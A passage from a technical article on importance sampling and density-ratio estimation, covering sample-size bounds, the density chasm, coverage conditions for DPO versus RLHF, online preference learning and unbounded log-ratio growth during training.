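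E_ref[w²] = (1 + χ²₁)^T.

Chen and colleagues give this as the reason that even mildly thin overlap at each step becomes severe over a sequence. (Overlap is thin when the ratio exists everywhere but is very large on responses that the reference almost never produces.) If the second moment of the per-token ratio is 1.02, the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the policy typically makes a token about 14% more or less likely than the reference does. Over 500 tokens, the second moment grows to 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, so it would take about 20,000 reference responses to match one from the policy.

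| Tokens | Second moment at 1.01 per token | Second moment at 1.02 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 145 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 400 million |

Real tokens are not independent, and fine-tuning does not change every position equally. If only 50 of the 500 tokens have a second moment of 1.02 and the rest are unchanged, the total is 2.7. But a few large ratios can outweigh many small ones. If the policy raises one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.02 and lowers the alternatives in proportion, the second moment at that position is 1.36, which multiplies the total by about as much as sixteen positions at 1.02. Chen and colleagues therefore advise controlling the tail of the one-step ratio rather than its mean.

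### How many samples are enough?

The variance suggests that importance sampling needs about χ² samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that the number is often much smaller, roughly exp(KL). Let L = KL(π‖π_ref), let Y be a response sampled from the policy, and let f be the quantity to average. With n = exp(L + t) independent samples from the reference, for t ≥ 0, the expected absolute error is at most

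√E_π[f²] · ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log w(Y) > L + t/2) ).

With only n = exp(L − t) samples, the average weight, which ought to be 1, is at least 1 − δ with probability no greater than

e^(−t/2) + P(log w(Y) ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ).

A sample size well above exp(L) is enough, and one well below it is too small, if the policy's support lies inside the reference's, f has a finite second moment under the policy, and log w stays close to its mean L when responses come from the policy. If log w typically differs from L by s nats, the required sample size may be larger or smaller than exp(L) by a factor of up to about e^s.

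When log w is nearly constant across the policy's responses, almost all of them have w close to exp(L), so the reference produces responses from that group with a probability of only about exp(−L). A sample of fewer than roughly exp(L) responses from the reference will probably include none of them, and every weight in it will be too small.

The necessity half is a worst-case result, showing that the estimate fails for the constant function f = 1 but not that it fails for every f. The sufficiency half gives a loose bound, which Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to tighten. The bound's first term doesn't fall to 0.1 until the sample size reaches 10,000 times exp(L).

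A related theorem covers rare behaviours, for which a small absolute error is not good enough. To estimate how often the policy produces such a behaviour with a small relative error, the theorem replaces π in the KL divergence with π restricted to that behaviour. For response C, the divergence is then log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, and exp(4.6) is 100, the number of reference samples in which C appears once on average.

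### Why KL and chi-squared disagree

Both quantities summarise w over the policy's responses. The KL divergence is the average of log w, while 1 + χ² is the average of w itself. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ log(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)).

The gap is large when a few responses have enormous ratios, because these dominate an average of w but have much less effect on an average of log w. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example with coins. If the reference is 100 flips of a fair coin and the policy is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the KL divergence is 8.2 nats. This implies a sample size of about 3,700, while the chi-squared divergence implies about 2.8 million. In the 500-token example, the KL divergence is about 5 nats, which implies exp(5), or about 150 samples, compared with 20,000 for chi-squared. The log-ratio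 has a standard deviation of about 3 nats, so the figure of 150 could be off by a factor of twenty either way.

A problem can even look solvable by its KL divergence and unsolvable by its chi-squared divergence. If two normal distributions have the same mean, and the target has twice the standard deviation of the distribution that supplies the samples, the KL divergence is only 0.8 nats but the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

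Controlling the mean squared error requires the chi-squared number, because that error includes the very rare sample in which one huge weight ruins the estimate. A developer who only needs to be close to the right answer most of the time can use the KL number, as long as f is not extreme where w is extreme. That condition matters because, as Sanz-Alonso shows, importance sampling with far fewer than χ² samples has at least an even chance of failing on either the total weight or the average of w. This doesn't contradict the other theorem, whose error bound grows with the second moment of f and is useless when f is w.

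Neither divergence is easy to check from the sample, since the responses with the largest weights are the ones most likely to be absent. In the three-response example, a sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no C. A sample of 45 As and 5 Bs gives an effective sample size of 42, although 50/1.42 is only 35, because C is missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis found the same problem with the estimated standard error in the coin example. The standard error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even at sizes where the estimate was still wrong.

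They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only when that average is small, for example below 1%. This catches the failure in the coin example but not every failure. They construct a case in which all the weights in the sample are equal and one very important outcome has not yet appeared.

### Learning a ratio across a wide gap

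So far w has been known, but estimating an unknown ratio from samples is harder. With unlimited samples, the logistic classifier from the previous section would recover the ratio exactly. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) uses this result for a range of statistical problems.

With limited samples, the classifier can be nearly perfect while the ratio is badly wrong. An output of 0.999 implies a ratio of about a thousand and an output of 0.999999 implies a million, yet both classify the example correctly and their losses differ by only 0.001. When two distributions barely overlap, the classifier is confident and correct on almost every example, so the data do little to determine the ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, estimating the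 ratio by classification usually worked when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats (exp(20) is about 500 million) and was often severely inaccurate above that.

A one-dimensional example isolates the cause by comparing a bell curve of width 10⁻⁶ with one of width 1. The classifier had the correct mathematical form and a single unknown parameter, set by grid search, so neither a wrong model nor poor optimisation could explain a failure. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far off. Over the range tested, exponential increases in sample size reduced the error only linearly. The KL divergence of the narrow curve from the wide one is only about 13 nats, so estimation can fail even below the 20-nat rule of thumb.

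### Telescoping and its costs

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to put intermediate distributions between the two and multiply the ratios of neighbours:

p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (p_{m−1}/p_m).

Each factor compares two distributions that a classifier can't easily tell apart. Two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres 8 apart have a KL divergence of 32 nats. If seven more curves are spaced evenly between them, the KL divergence between neighbouring curves is only 0.5 nats. Rhodes and colleagues make the intermediate samples by blending pairs of samples, one from each of the two original distributions, or, for discrete data, by taking some components from one sample and some from the other.

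On the one-dimensional example, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On Gaussian variables with 320 dimensions, it accurately estimated divergences as large as 80 nats.

When the ratio is split, the errors of the separate log-ratios add up. These errors can also be larger than they appear in training, because each classifier learns from samples of its two neighbouring distributions, but the final estimate requires all of them to be accurate at the same point. That point is often unlike the samples most of them were trained on. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch and found it harmless in their experiments.

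Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, used four classifiers to bridge two narrow, well-separated bell curves. Each classifier was accurate on the distributions it was trained on but inaccurate on samples from the two original curves, and the product of their ratio estimates was also inaccurate on those samples.

Their alternative trains one multinomial classifier to tell all the distributions apart, including the two at the ends, p and q. The classifier gives each distribution a score h, and log(p/q) = h_p − h_q. Because every score is trained on samples from every distribution, the estimate applies wherever any of them has data. The table compares the three methods' estimates of a KL divergence, in nats.

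| Dimensions | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 320 | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The single classifier's estimate is between 20 and 29 nats whatever the true value is. The multinomial method is much closer, but it can err in either direction, and Srivastava and colleagues give no bound on its error. The set-up also made the estimate easier, because the log-ratio of two Gaussians is a quadratic function and the classifier's scores were quadratic too, so a good fit where there was data would extend correctly to where there was none. The method stayed within about 10% of the true value on several heavier-tailed distributions that don't have this form, but nobody knows a comparably simple formula for the log-ratio of two distributions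 over text.

### What carries over to language models

The density chasm does not affect evaluating w when both models already exist. Responses with zero probability under the reference are a separate problem that more samples can't solve.

Averages reweighted by w do have sampling error, and the exp(KL) rule applies to them directly. At an average log-ratio of 0.04 nats per token, a 500-token response is 20 nats from the reference, so evaluating the new policy with old ratings would take hundreds of millions of them. Sampling new responses from the policy and having people rate them would take far less work. With samples from the policy, the KL penalty can also be estimated without weights, although that estimate still has sampling error.

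Target ratios learned from pairs also have sampling error, but the size of a target ratio is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. For the 80% preference at β = 0.1 in the previous section, w must differ between the two responses by a factor of about a million, but DPO's classifier only has to output log-odds of 1.39. The difficulty is that dividing by β magnifies any error in the log-odds tenfold. If the estimated preference is 82% instead of 80%, the log-odds change by 0.13 and the gap in log w changes by 1.3 nats, which changes the ratio between the two values of w by a factor of 3.7.

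DIL, which estimates the ratio of the chosen responses' density to the reference model's, is more exposed to a density chasm. If a much stronger model wrote the chosen responses, a classifier may separate them from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the loss then barely constrains the size of the ratio. One solution is to add intermediate distributions between the two, and updating the reference during training has a similar effect.

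### Splitting a response into tokens or turns

Two methods from 2026 split the ratio into parts along the response. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), which matches a ratio at every token using ordinary preferences between whole responses. TBPO assumes that at each position, the probability that the preferred response's next token beats the rejected response's next token follows a Bradley–Terry model. In one version, a token's score is the total reward expected from choosing it and letting the reference model write the rest.

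The two tokens follow different prefixes, so the normalising constants no longer cancel as they do in DPO. The model ratio at position t becomes

R_t = [ (w_t^l / w_t^w) · (Z_t^l / Z_t^w) ]^β,

where w_t is the ratio for a single token, Z_t is the normalising constant for the text before it, and the superscripts w and l mark the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred prefix is already the more promising one, the Z factor is below one and the single next token gets less of the credit. Nguyen and colleagues either train a small extra output on the language model to predict log Z, or score tokens by how much better they are than the reference's average choice, which replaces the Z factor with a difference of KL divergences. They then apply the scaled Basu loss from BPO at each position and average over the length of the shorter response.

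| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| TDPO (token-level) | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO (token-level) | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| TBPO, learned log Z | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO, KL difference | 60.7 | 70.5 |

These scores are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. TBPO scores highest on both models, and the choice of correction hardly affects the result. BPO, which uses the same loss on whole responses, does worse than DPO here, so the loss alone can't explain the gain. But benchmark accuracy doesn't measure how well the model estimates a ratio, and TBPO differs from BPO in other ways, such as averaging over positions.

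The token-level assumption is also strong. Nguyen and colleagues define the preference between two partial responses as the product of the token-level preferences. If the first response wins each of two positions with probability 0.8, the product is 0.64 for that response and 0.04 for the other, which don't add up to one. The product is the probability that one response wins at every position, which is not what people report when they pick the better answer.

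Matching single tokens also does not stop errors from accumulating in the sum of their log-ratios. With 500 tokens and a typical error of 0.02 nats at each, the total error is about 0.45 nats if the errors are independent and 10 nats if they all have the same sign. Chen and colleagues warn that taking logarithms does not by itself guarantee the slower growth.

Agents alternate between acting and reading the results, so a turn is a natural unit for them. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends DIL by raising each turn's ratio to a power before multiplying the ratios together. The power is smaller for turns whose tokens had a high average log-probability under the reference, and larger for uncertain turns, on the view that the model has more left to learn from them. Unless every power is one, the product is no longer w, so the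 method changes the quantity it estimates in order to emphasize uncertain turns.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated laboratory tasks. The average reward on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks was 86.6 with DPO, 88.8 with DIL and 90.1 with the turn-weighted method. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, it was 62.8, 63.7 and 64.5, respectively. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, Llama-2-7B answered 33.8% exactly right with the turn-weighted method and 26.4% with DPO.

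Most of this improvement doesn't come from the turn weights. When Zhao and colleagues removed them and kept the density ratio loss, the scores on unfamiliar tasks were still 89.3 on ALFWorld and 63.9 on ScienceWorld. The weights added 0.8 and 0.6 points, about as much as the results varied between training runs.

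## What can be learned about responses that the reference or the data never cover?

The sampling errors in the previous section shrink with more data. But more samples give no information about a response that the sampler cannot produce, and a preference between two responses does not by itself determine the score of a third. For responses the data don't cover, a fitted log-ratio is at best an extrapolation.

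### Missing support and thin overlap

Chen and colleagues distinguish several levels of mismatch between two distributions. In what they call non-coverage, the policy can produce responses to which the reference gives zero probability, so the ratio w is undefined for them. In thin overlap, w exists everywhere but is unbounded, and its variance may be infinite. In singularity, the two distributions have no outcomes in common. The survey treats a single impossible step as enough to make two whole distributions singular, which is too strong for language models because responses that avoid the impossible token still have defined ratios.

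Thin overlap and non-coverage need different treatment. Under thin overlap, the reference's rated responses determine the policy's average rating, but the estimate has high variance. One remedy is to truncate the weights by replacing every w above some limit with that limit, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. Under non-coverage, the average is unidentified, which means that even an unlimited sample is compatible with different values.

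Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and the policy gives 10% of its probability to responses the reference cannot produce. If the other 90% contributes 0.63 to the average, the true average lies between 0.63 and 0.73. More samples from the reference would not narrow that range. Only an added assumption could, for example that similar responses receive similar ratings. Truncating the weights would give one stable number with a small standard error, but nothing in the data would show where in the range the truth lies. Chen and colleagues describe this as a common misdiagnosis, in which analysts treat missing support as a variance problem. The opposite mistake is to report wide bounds when the overlap is merely thin, which discards information in the data.

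### Where the gaps are in a language model

Because a softmax never outputs zero, w has an upper bound for any maximum response length, though the bound is extremely large. Exact zeros come from the sampling procedure. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both give every other token zero probability.

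Truncating a little probability at each step can exclude most long responses. If truncation removes 1% of the probability at every step, only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the 500-token responses that the full reference model writes could still appear, because each of the others contains at least one excluded token. A developer who samples this way and then computes w from the full softmax gets only finite values, but no weighting of the sampled responses can supply ratings for the excluded ones.

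Without truncation, the gaps are practical: many responses have a computable w but are too rare ever to turn up in a dataset.

Coverage by the reference also differs from coverage by the preference pairs. The reference's probabilities determine whether the density ratio w exists and how large it has to be for the policy to produce a response often, while the pairs determine whether people's preferences constrain w. When the reference writes the responses in the pairs, the two roughly coincide, although a response with a probability of 1% is missing from 200 samples 13% of the time. When other models write them, as in UltraFeedback, the pairs can cover responses that the reference would almost never write. If the reference often writes a response that nobody has compared, w is known exactly, but there is no direct evidence that it reflects quality.

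### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, y1, y2 and y3, with reference probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. People prefer y1 to y2 with odds of 3 to 1, β is 1, and no preference pair contains y3. The DPO loss then depends only on w(y1)/w(y2), where w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y), and is lowest when this quotient is 3. This requires π(y1)/π(y2) = 3 × 0.50/0.49 ≈ 3.06, but y3 can have any probability below 1.

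| Response | Reference | Policy A | w under A | Policy B | w under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.753 | 1.51 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| y2 | 0.49 | 0.246 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| y3 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.960 | 96 |

Both policies reach the minimum loss of 0.562 nats per pair. Policy A's implicit reward predicts that people would prefer y1 to y3 by 15 to 1, while Policy B's predicts that they would prefer y3 to y1 by about 1,600 to 1. More comparisons of y1 with y2 would not help to choose between the policies.

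The construction comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which compares DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In their example, the reference gives y1 and y2 half the probability each and y3 none, and the data contain a single pair, which prefers y1 to y2. Any policy that never produces y2 minimises the DPO loss, including one that produces y1 10% of the time and y3 90% of the time. They prove that every policy reinforcement learning can reach, using a reward model fitted to the same pairs, also minimises the DPO loss, but that reinforcement learning cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it.

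That version assumes that one response is preferred with certainty, which implies an infinite reward gap, and that a reference probability is exactly zero. The example in the table needs neither assumption. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives another variant, in which the pairs come from the reference itself and there is no estimation error, so fresher or additional data does not remove the ambiguity.

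### What DPO and online RLHF need

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalised these examples as theorems about coverage in *The Importance of Online Data*. Their strong condition, global coverage, requires a constant C such that no policy gives any response more than C times its reference probability. A policy can put all its probability on one response, so C must be at least the reciprocal of the smallest reference probability, or 100 in the example above. If DPO's implicit reward, including its normalising constant, matches the true reward on the reference's responses with a mean squared error of ε, then the policy's KL-penalised objective falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to C√ε.

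Without global coverage, DPO has no such guarantee, even with a bounded reward. If the reference gives y3 zero probability and the implicit reward is too low by √ε on both y1 and y2, the policy's probabilities for y1 and y2 add up to less than one, and the remainder goes to y3. With √ε = 0.01 and β = 1, the remainder is only 1%, but it makes the KL divergence infinite and the objective minus infinity.

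Reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model needs only a weaker condition. If the model's outputs always lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference is at most 2R/β, so the constant C only has to bound w for policies within that limit. The reward model has no more information about y3 than DPO does, but the bounded reward and a KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses keep the policy close to the reference. That penalty would distinguish the two policies in the table, whose divergences from the reference are 0.14 and 4.26 nats.

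The amount of protection depends on β. If all rewards in the example lie between −1 and 1 and β is 1, the optimal policy gives y3 a probability of at most 3.6%. With β = 0.1, which is more typical in practice, that probability can reach 99.4% under the same reward limits.

The constants are also too large to predict errors in real models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so C is at least that large. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) likewise concludes that uniform coverage of all prompts and responses is extremely hard to achieve. Song and colleagues' weaker constant is always finite, but they acknowledge that it can grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence. The theorems are better read as explaining why the two methods can behave differently on the same pairs.

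Song and colleagues tested a change to DPO based on the theory. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the existing pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new responses from the current policy, which need no labels. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
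| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so the larger DPO model had moved at least 1.3 nats per token. The new penalty reduced the drift and improved the summaries, as the theory predicts. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better, a possibility outside their coverage argument.

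### Is global coverage enough, and does training find the bad policies?

Gopalan and colleagues object that DPO can fail even with perfect coverage, as it did in their three-response example with a uniform reference. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference's responses. That assumption fails when the policy class cannot express the true reward. Global coverage is therefore sufficient only if the policy class can fit the reward.

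They also doubt that DPO would ever produce the policy in Song and colleagues' counterexample. The doubt is reasonable, since training may never reach a policy that minimises the loss. Suppose each response in the table has its own logit (the number the softmax exponentiates) and gradient descent starts from the reference. Every update raises the logit of y1 and lowers that of y2 by the same amount, while the logit of y3 stays fixed. Training ends at probabilities of 0.747, 0.244 and 0.009, much closer to Policy A than to Policy B. In reply to Xu and colleagues, *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves the limiting case, that a response outside the data with zero reference probability keeps zero probability throughout DPO training.

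This is reassuring when the missing response is bad, but discouraging when it is good. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that a high-reward response missing from the pairs receives no gradient, so DPO cannot make it more likely. They let each response's log-ratio vary freely and ignore the small change that normalisation causes, such as the fall from 0.010 to 0.009 above.

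Song and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. They ran DPO on 500 responses, treating each as independent, with pairs that covered only half of them, and the average probability of the uncovered half rose. Plain gradient descent on separate logits cannot produce that rise from a uniform reference. Its updates to the covered logits always sum to zero, so the sum of their exponentials can only grow, which lowers the uncovered half's share of the probability. The rise must therefore depend on something else in the set-up, such as the optimiser.

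### The network's own generalisation

In a real language model, responses share parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others with similar wording, format or reasoning. The pairs alone don't determine what happens to the probability of y3, which also depends on the network's architecture and training history.

Song and colleagues illustrate the benign case with a linear model in which y2's features lie exactly halfway between those of y1 and y3, so comparing y1 with y2 also determines the reward of y3. (Their printed reward weights make y3 the worst response, but swapping the weights gives the intended result.) If y1 and y2 have rewards of 1 and 5.5, y3 gets a reward of 10. Starting from equal probabilities with β = 1, the optimum gives y3 98.9%, and both responses in the data become less likely. This is correct if rewards really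 are linear in these features, but the same pairs would produce the same policy even if people would dislike y3.

A larger simulation used 100 responses with 16 features each and 10,000 preference pairs drawn from only half of the responses. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning, the probability of the preferred responses fell, while the probability of the best response, which appeared in none of the pairs, rose. The rewards were again linear by construction.

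Xu and colleagues found a harmful case in a small neural network with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the preference pairs did not cover it. PPO, with its KL penalty, kept the probability of such responses low.

Evidence from language models shows that probability leaves the training pairs, but where it goes is less clear. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses during DPO training and found that it gradually declined. This suggests that probability moved to other responses, but the decline happens in both the benign case and the harmful one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the displaced probability tends to go to responses that were already likely before DPO, which would make a shift to a very rare response like y3 unusual.

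Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Its success rate fell from 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning to zero, whereas PPO reached 22.4%. The DPO model also wrote many meaningless code fragments. DPO seems to have shifted probability to responses outside the training pairs, although the experiment did not separate that cause from others.

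Pan and colleagues tested which responses the pairs need to contain. They started from a supervised fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality. They measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
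| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the quality of the chosen response shifts the win rate by almost 11 points, compared with 3 for the rejected response. This agrees with the theorem, because DPO can directly raise the probability of good responses only if they are in the training pairs. But these win rates come from a separate benchmark, and a model in which every response moved independently would gain nothing on prompts outside the training data, so the whole improvement depends on generalisation, which the theorem leaves out.

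### What online sampling does and does not repair

In online training, developers repeatedly sample responses from the current policy, have people or another model compare them, and update the policy on the new pairs. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse DPO trained this way in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Their measure of coverage compares how much the features of responses vary under the target policy and under the sampling policy, and it can be much smaller than the largest density ratio. Each successful update moves the policy closer to the target, which improves the coverage of the next batch.

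Let C be the worst coverage constant within a distance R of the target, where R limits how far the target's parameters can lie from the reference's. To reduce the parameter error to e, a learner restricted to samples from the starting model needs on the order of C/e² pairs in the worst case. Online DPO needs about R²/e² or C·log(R/e) pairs, whichever is larger. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and e = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the restricted learner needs a million pairs, while online DPO needs about 39,000.

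The proof assumes a linear softmax policy that can represent the target, and an annotator whose choices follow the true preferences. If the annotator is biased, the policy converges to the annotator's preferences instead. The amount of data online training needs still depends on C, because the first batch comes from the starting model and must be large enough to contain some information about the target.

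The two policies in the table show why online sampling corrects some errors faster than others. Policy B produces y3 almost all the time, so about 8 of every 100 pairs would compare it with y1 or y2. If people dislike y3, the error will show up quickly. Policy A produces y3 once in a thousand responses, so there is an 82% chance that none of 100 pairs would include it, compared with 13% under the reference. If y3 is the best response, Policy A has made it harder to discover.

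New samples have helped unevenly in practice. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset of safety and helpfulness preferences. With ordinary DPO, the model's responses were safe 71.8% of the time. Two rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, labelled by a reward model, raised this to 99.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from −1.6 to −3.3, compared with 4.5 for PPO. Each round also replaced the reference model, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sampling. On CodeContests, repeated rounds brought the success rate only to 3.2%, compared with 15.2% before DPO. Pan and colleagues mixed in pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained. When 10% of the data consisted of these pairs, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones.

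If developers can't get new labels, they can be pessimistic about unfamiliar responses. Xiong and colleagues prove guarantees for an approach that scores each response by a conservative estimate of its reward, so uncertainty lowers the score. In the example, this would favour Policy A whether y3 was terrible or excellent.

Finding good responses that the policy rarely writes requires deliberate exploration. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to make the feature comparisons as informative as possible. In their linear setting, two rounds are enough and the amount of data needed no longer depends on C. Constructing that distribution means optimising over all possible responses to every prompt, which nobody can do for free-form text.

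## Why do fitted ratios run off to infinity, and what bounds them?

Preference pairs do not determine the scores of responses they omit, but training can also go wrong on the responses they include, by continuing to widen the log-ratio gap between two responses long after ranking them correctly. Statisticians had the same problem when they began to fit density ratios with neural networks.

### Train-loss hacking

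Every Bregman loss for a ratio r includes an average over numerator samples that decreases as r grows on them. With unlimited data, a second average over denominator samples limits this growth, because the denominator distribution also produces those points. But finite numerator and denominator samples of high-dimensional data rarely share a point, so a flexible network can output a huge ratio on the numerator samples and nearly zero on the denominator samples.

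Suppose the numerator and denominator samples come from the same distribution, so the true ratio is 1 everywhere. The true ratio then has an LSIF loss, ½E_de[r²] − E_nu[r], of −0.5. A network that outputs 1,000 on every numerator sample and 0 on every denominator sample has a loss of −1,000.

In *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, Kato and Teshima call this problem train-loss hacking. The LSIF and KLIEP losses have no lower bound and often diverge numerically. The logistic loss can't fall below zero, but on separable samples it approaches zero only as the ratio goes to infinity on the numerator samples. *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) proposes a loss with a lower bound as a remedy, but a lower bound alone is not enough, as the logistic loss shows. Capping the network's output also fails, because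 the output then equals the cap on the numerator samples.

Kato and Teshima's correction assumes that the true ratio never exceeds some limit. They choose a constant C smaller than the reciprocal of that limit, so C·p_nu is below p_de everywhere. It follows that the average of r² over the denominator distribution must be at least C times its average over the numerator distribution. For LSIF, they rewrite the loss as

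max( 0, ½E_de[r²] − (C/2)E_nu[r²] ) − E_nu[ r − (C/2)r² ].

With the full distributions, the difference in the first term is never negative, so the maximum changes nothing. In a finite sample the difference can turn negative, which is a sign of hacking, and the maximum then removes the gain from going below zero. The second term is lowest at r = 1/C, so larger ratios no longer help. A network can still minimise this loss by outputting 1/C on every numerator sample, but pushing the ratio to zero on the denominator samples does not lower the loss any further. In practice, Kato and Teshima also reverse the gradient step whenever the difference is negative.

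They tested the correction on outlier detection, using the ratio to separate one class of images from the rest. The score is the probability that a random image from the class gets a higher ratio than a random outlier. On five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, the same small network scored between 0.75 and 0.77 with plain LSIF and between 0.82 and 0.96 with the correction. The score depends only on how the ratios rank the images, so the ratios could still be wrong.

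A second test used two normal distributions whose means were 1 apart, with 1,000 samples from each. In 50 dimensions, the correction reduced a network's mean squared error from 8.7 to 1.6. However, a constant estimate of 1 would give an error of about 1.7 over the denominator distribution, so the correction recovered little of the ratio, although it stopped the estimates from diverging. It did better in 10 dimensions, with an error of 0.83.

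### A pair labelled once looks certain

When people disagree about a pair, the expected DPO loss is lowest at a finite gap. If 80% of people prefer one response, labels from the other 20% keep the gap from growing without limit. But preference datasets usually contain only one label per pair, which gives the same loss as unanimous agreement.

Let G be the gap log w(y_w) − log w(y_l). The DPO loss on the pair is log(1 + e^(−βG)), which keeps falling as G grows. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.01 requires a gap of 46 nats, and a loss of 0.001 requires 69. G grows more slowly as the loss falls, because the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks too. If the gap could move independently of everything else, then late in training, each tenfold increase in training time would add about 2.3/β nats, or 23 at β = 0.1.

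The other Bregman losses don't slow the gap's growth in this way. The KLIEP and LSIF losses for a pair fall to minus infinity as the gap grows, and so does the scaled Basu loss that Kim and colleagues recommend. At the 46-nat gap, the pair's gradient weight is 0.01 under the logistic loss, about 1 under KLIEP and 200 under LSIF. Kim and colleagues obtained good models with these losses, so limited training and shared parameters presumably kept the gaps from growing too large.

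### How preferred responses lose probability

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result for a policy with a separate parameter for each response, trained on pairs that share no responses. Every policy that minimises the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every pair, whatever the value of β, though β affects how fast training approaches that limit.

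As in Xu and colleagues' example with y1, y2 and y3, such a policy only has to give the rejected responses zero probability, and the preferred ones can have any positive probability, however small. The assumption of separate parameters is extreme, but Fisch and colleagues argue that a model with billions of parameters and one label per pair nearly satisfies it.

They also show how gradient descent can reach such a policy, using a model that ignores word order and draws every token from one distribution. For example, the vocabulary might be five tokens, a to e, that start out equally likely. If the preferred response is "a b c d" and the rejected one is "a b c e", DPO raises the score of d and lowers that of e by the same amount.

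| Response | Probability at the start | Probability at a gap of 4 nats |
|---|---|---|
| a b c d (preferred) | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |
| a b c e (rejected) | 0.0016 | 0.00001 |
| d d d d (not in the data) | 0.0016 | 0.24 |

The preferred response first becomes slightly more likely, up to a gap of about 1.3 nats. After that, d gains probability at the expense of a, b and c, which the preferred response also depends on. At β = 0.1 the DPO loss is still 0.51 at a gap of 4 nats, compared with 0.69 at the start, so training would continue. The damage comes sooner when the two responses are similar, so stopping early enough to protect similar pairs would underfit pairs that differ more.

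Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, found the same rise and fall in a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The log-probability of the preferred response increased slowly and then declined, while that of the rejected response fell throughout. They explain this with the gradients g_w and g_l of the two log-probabilities. In one small DPO step, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

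‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l.

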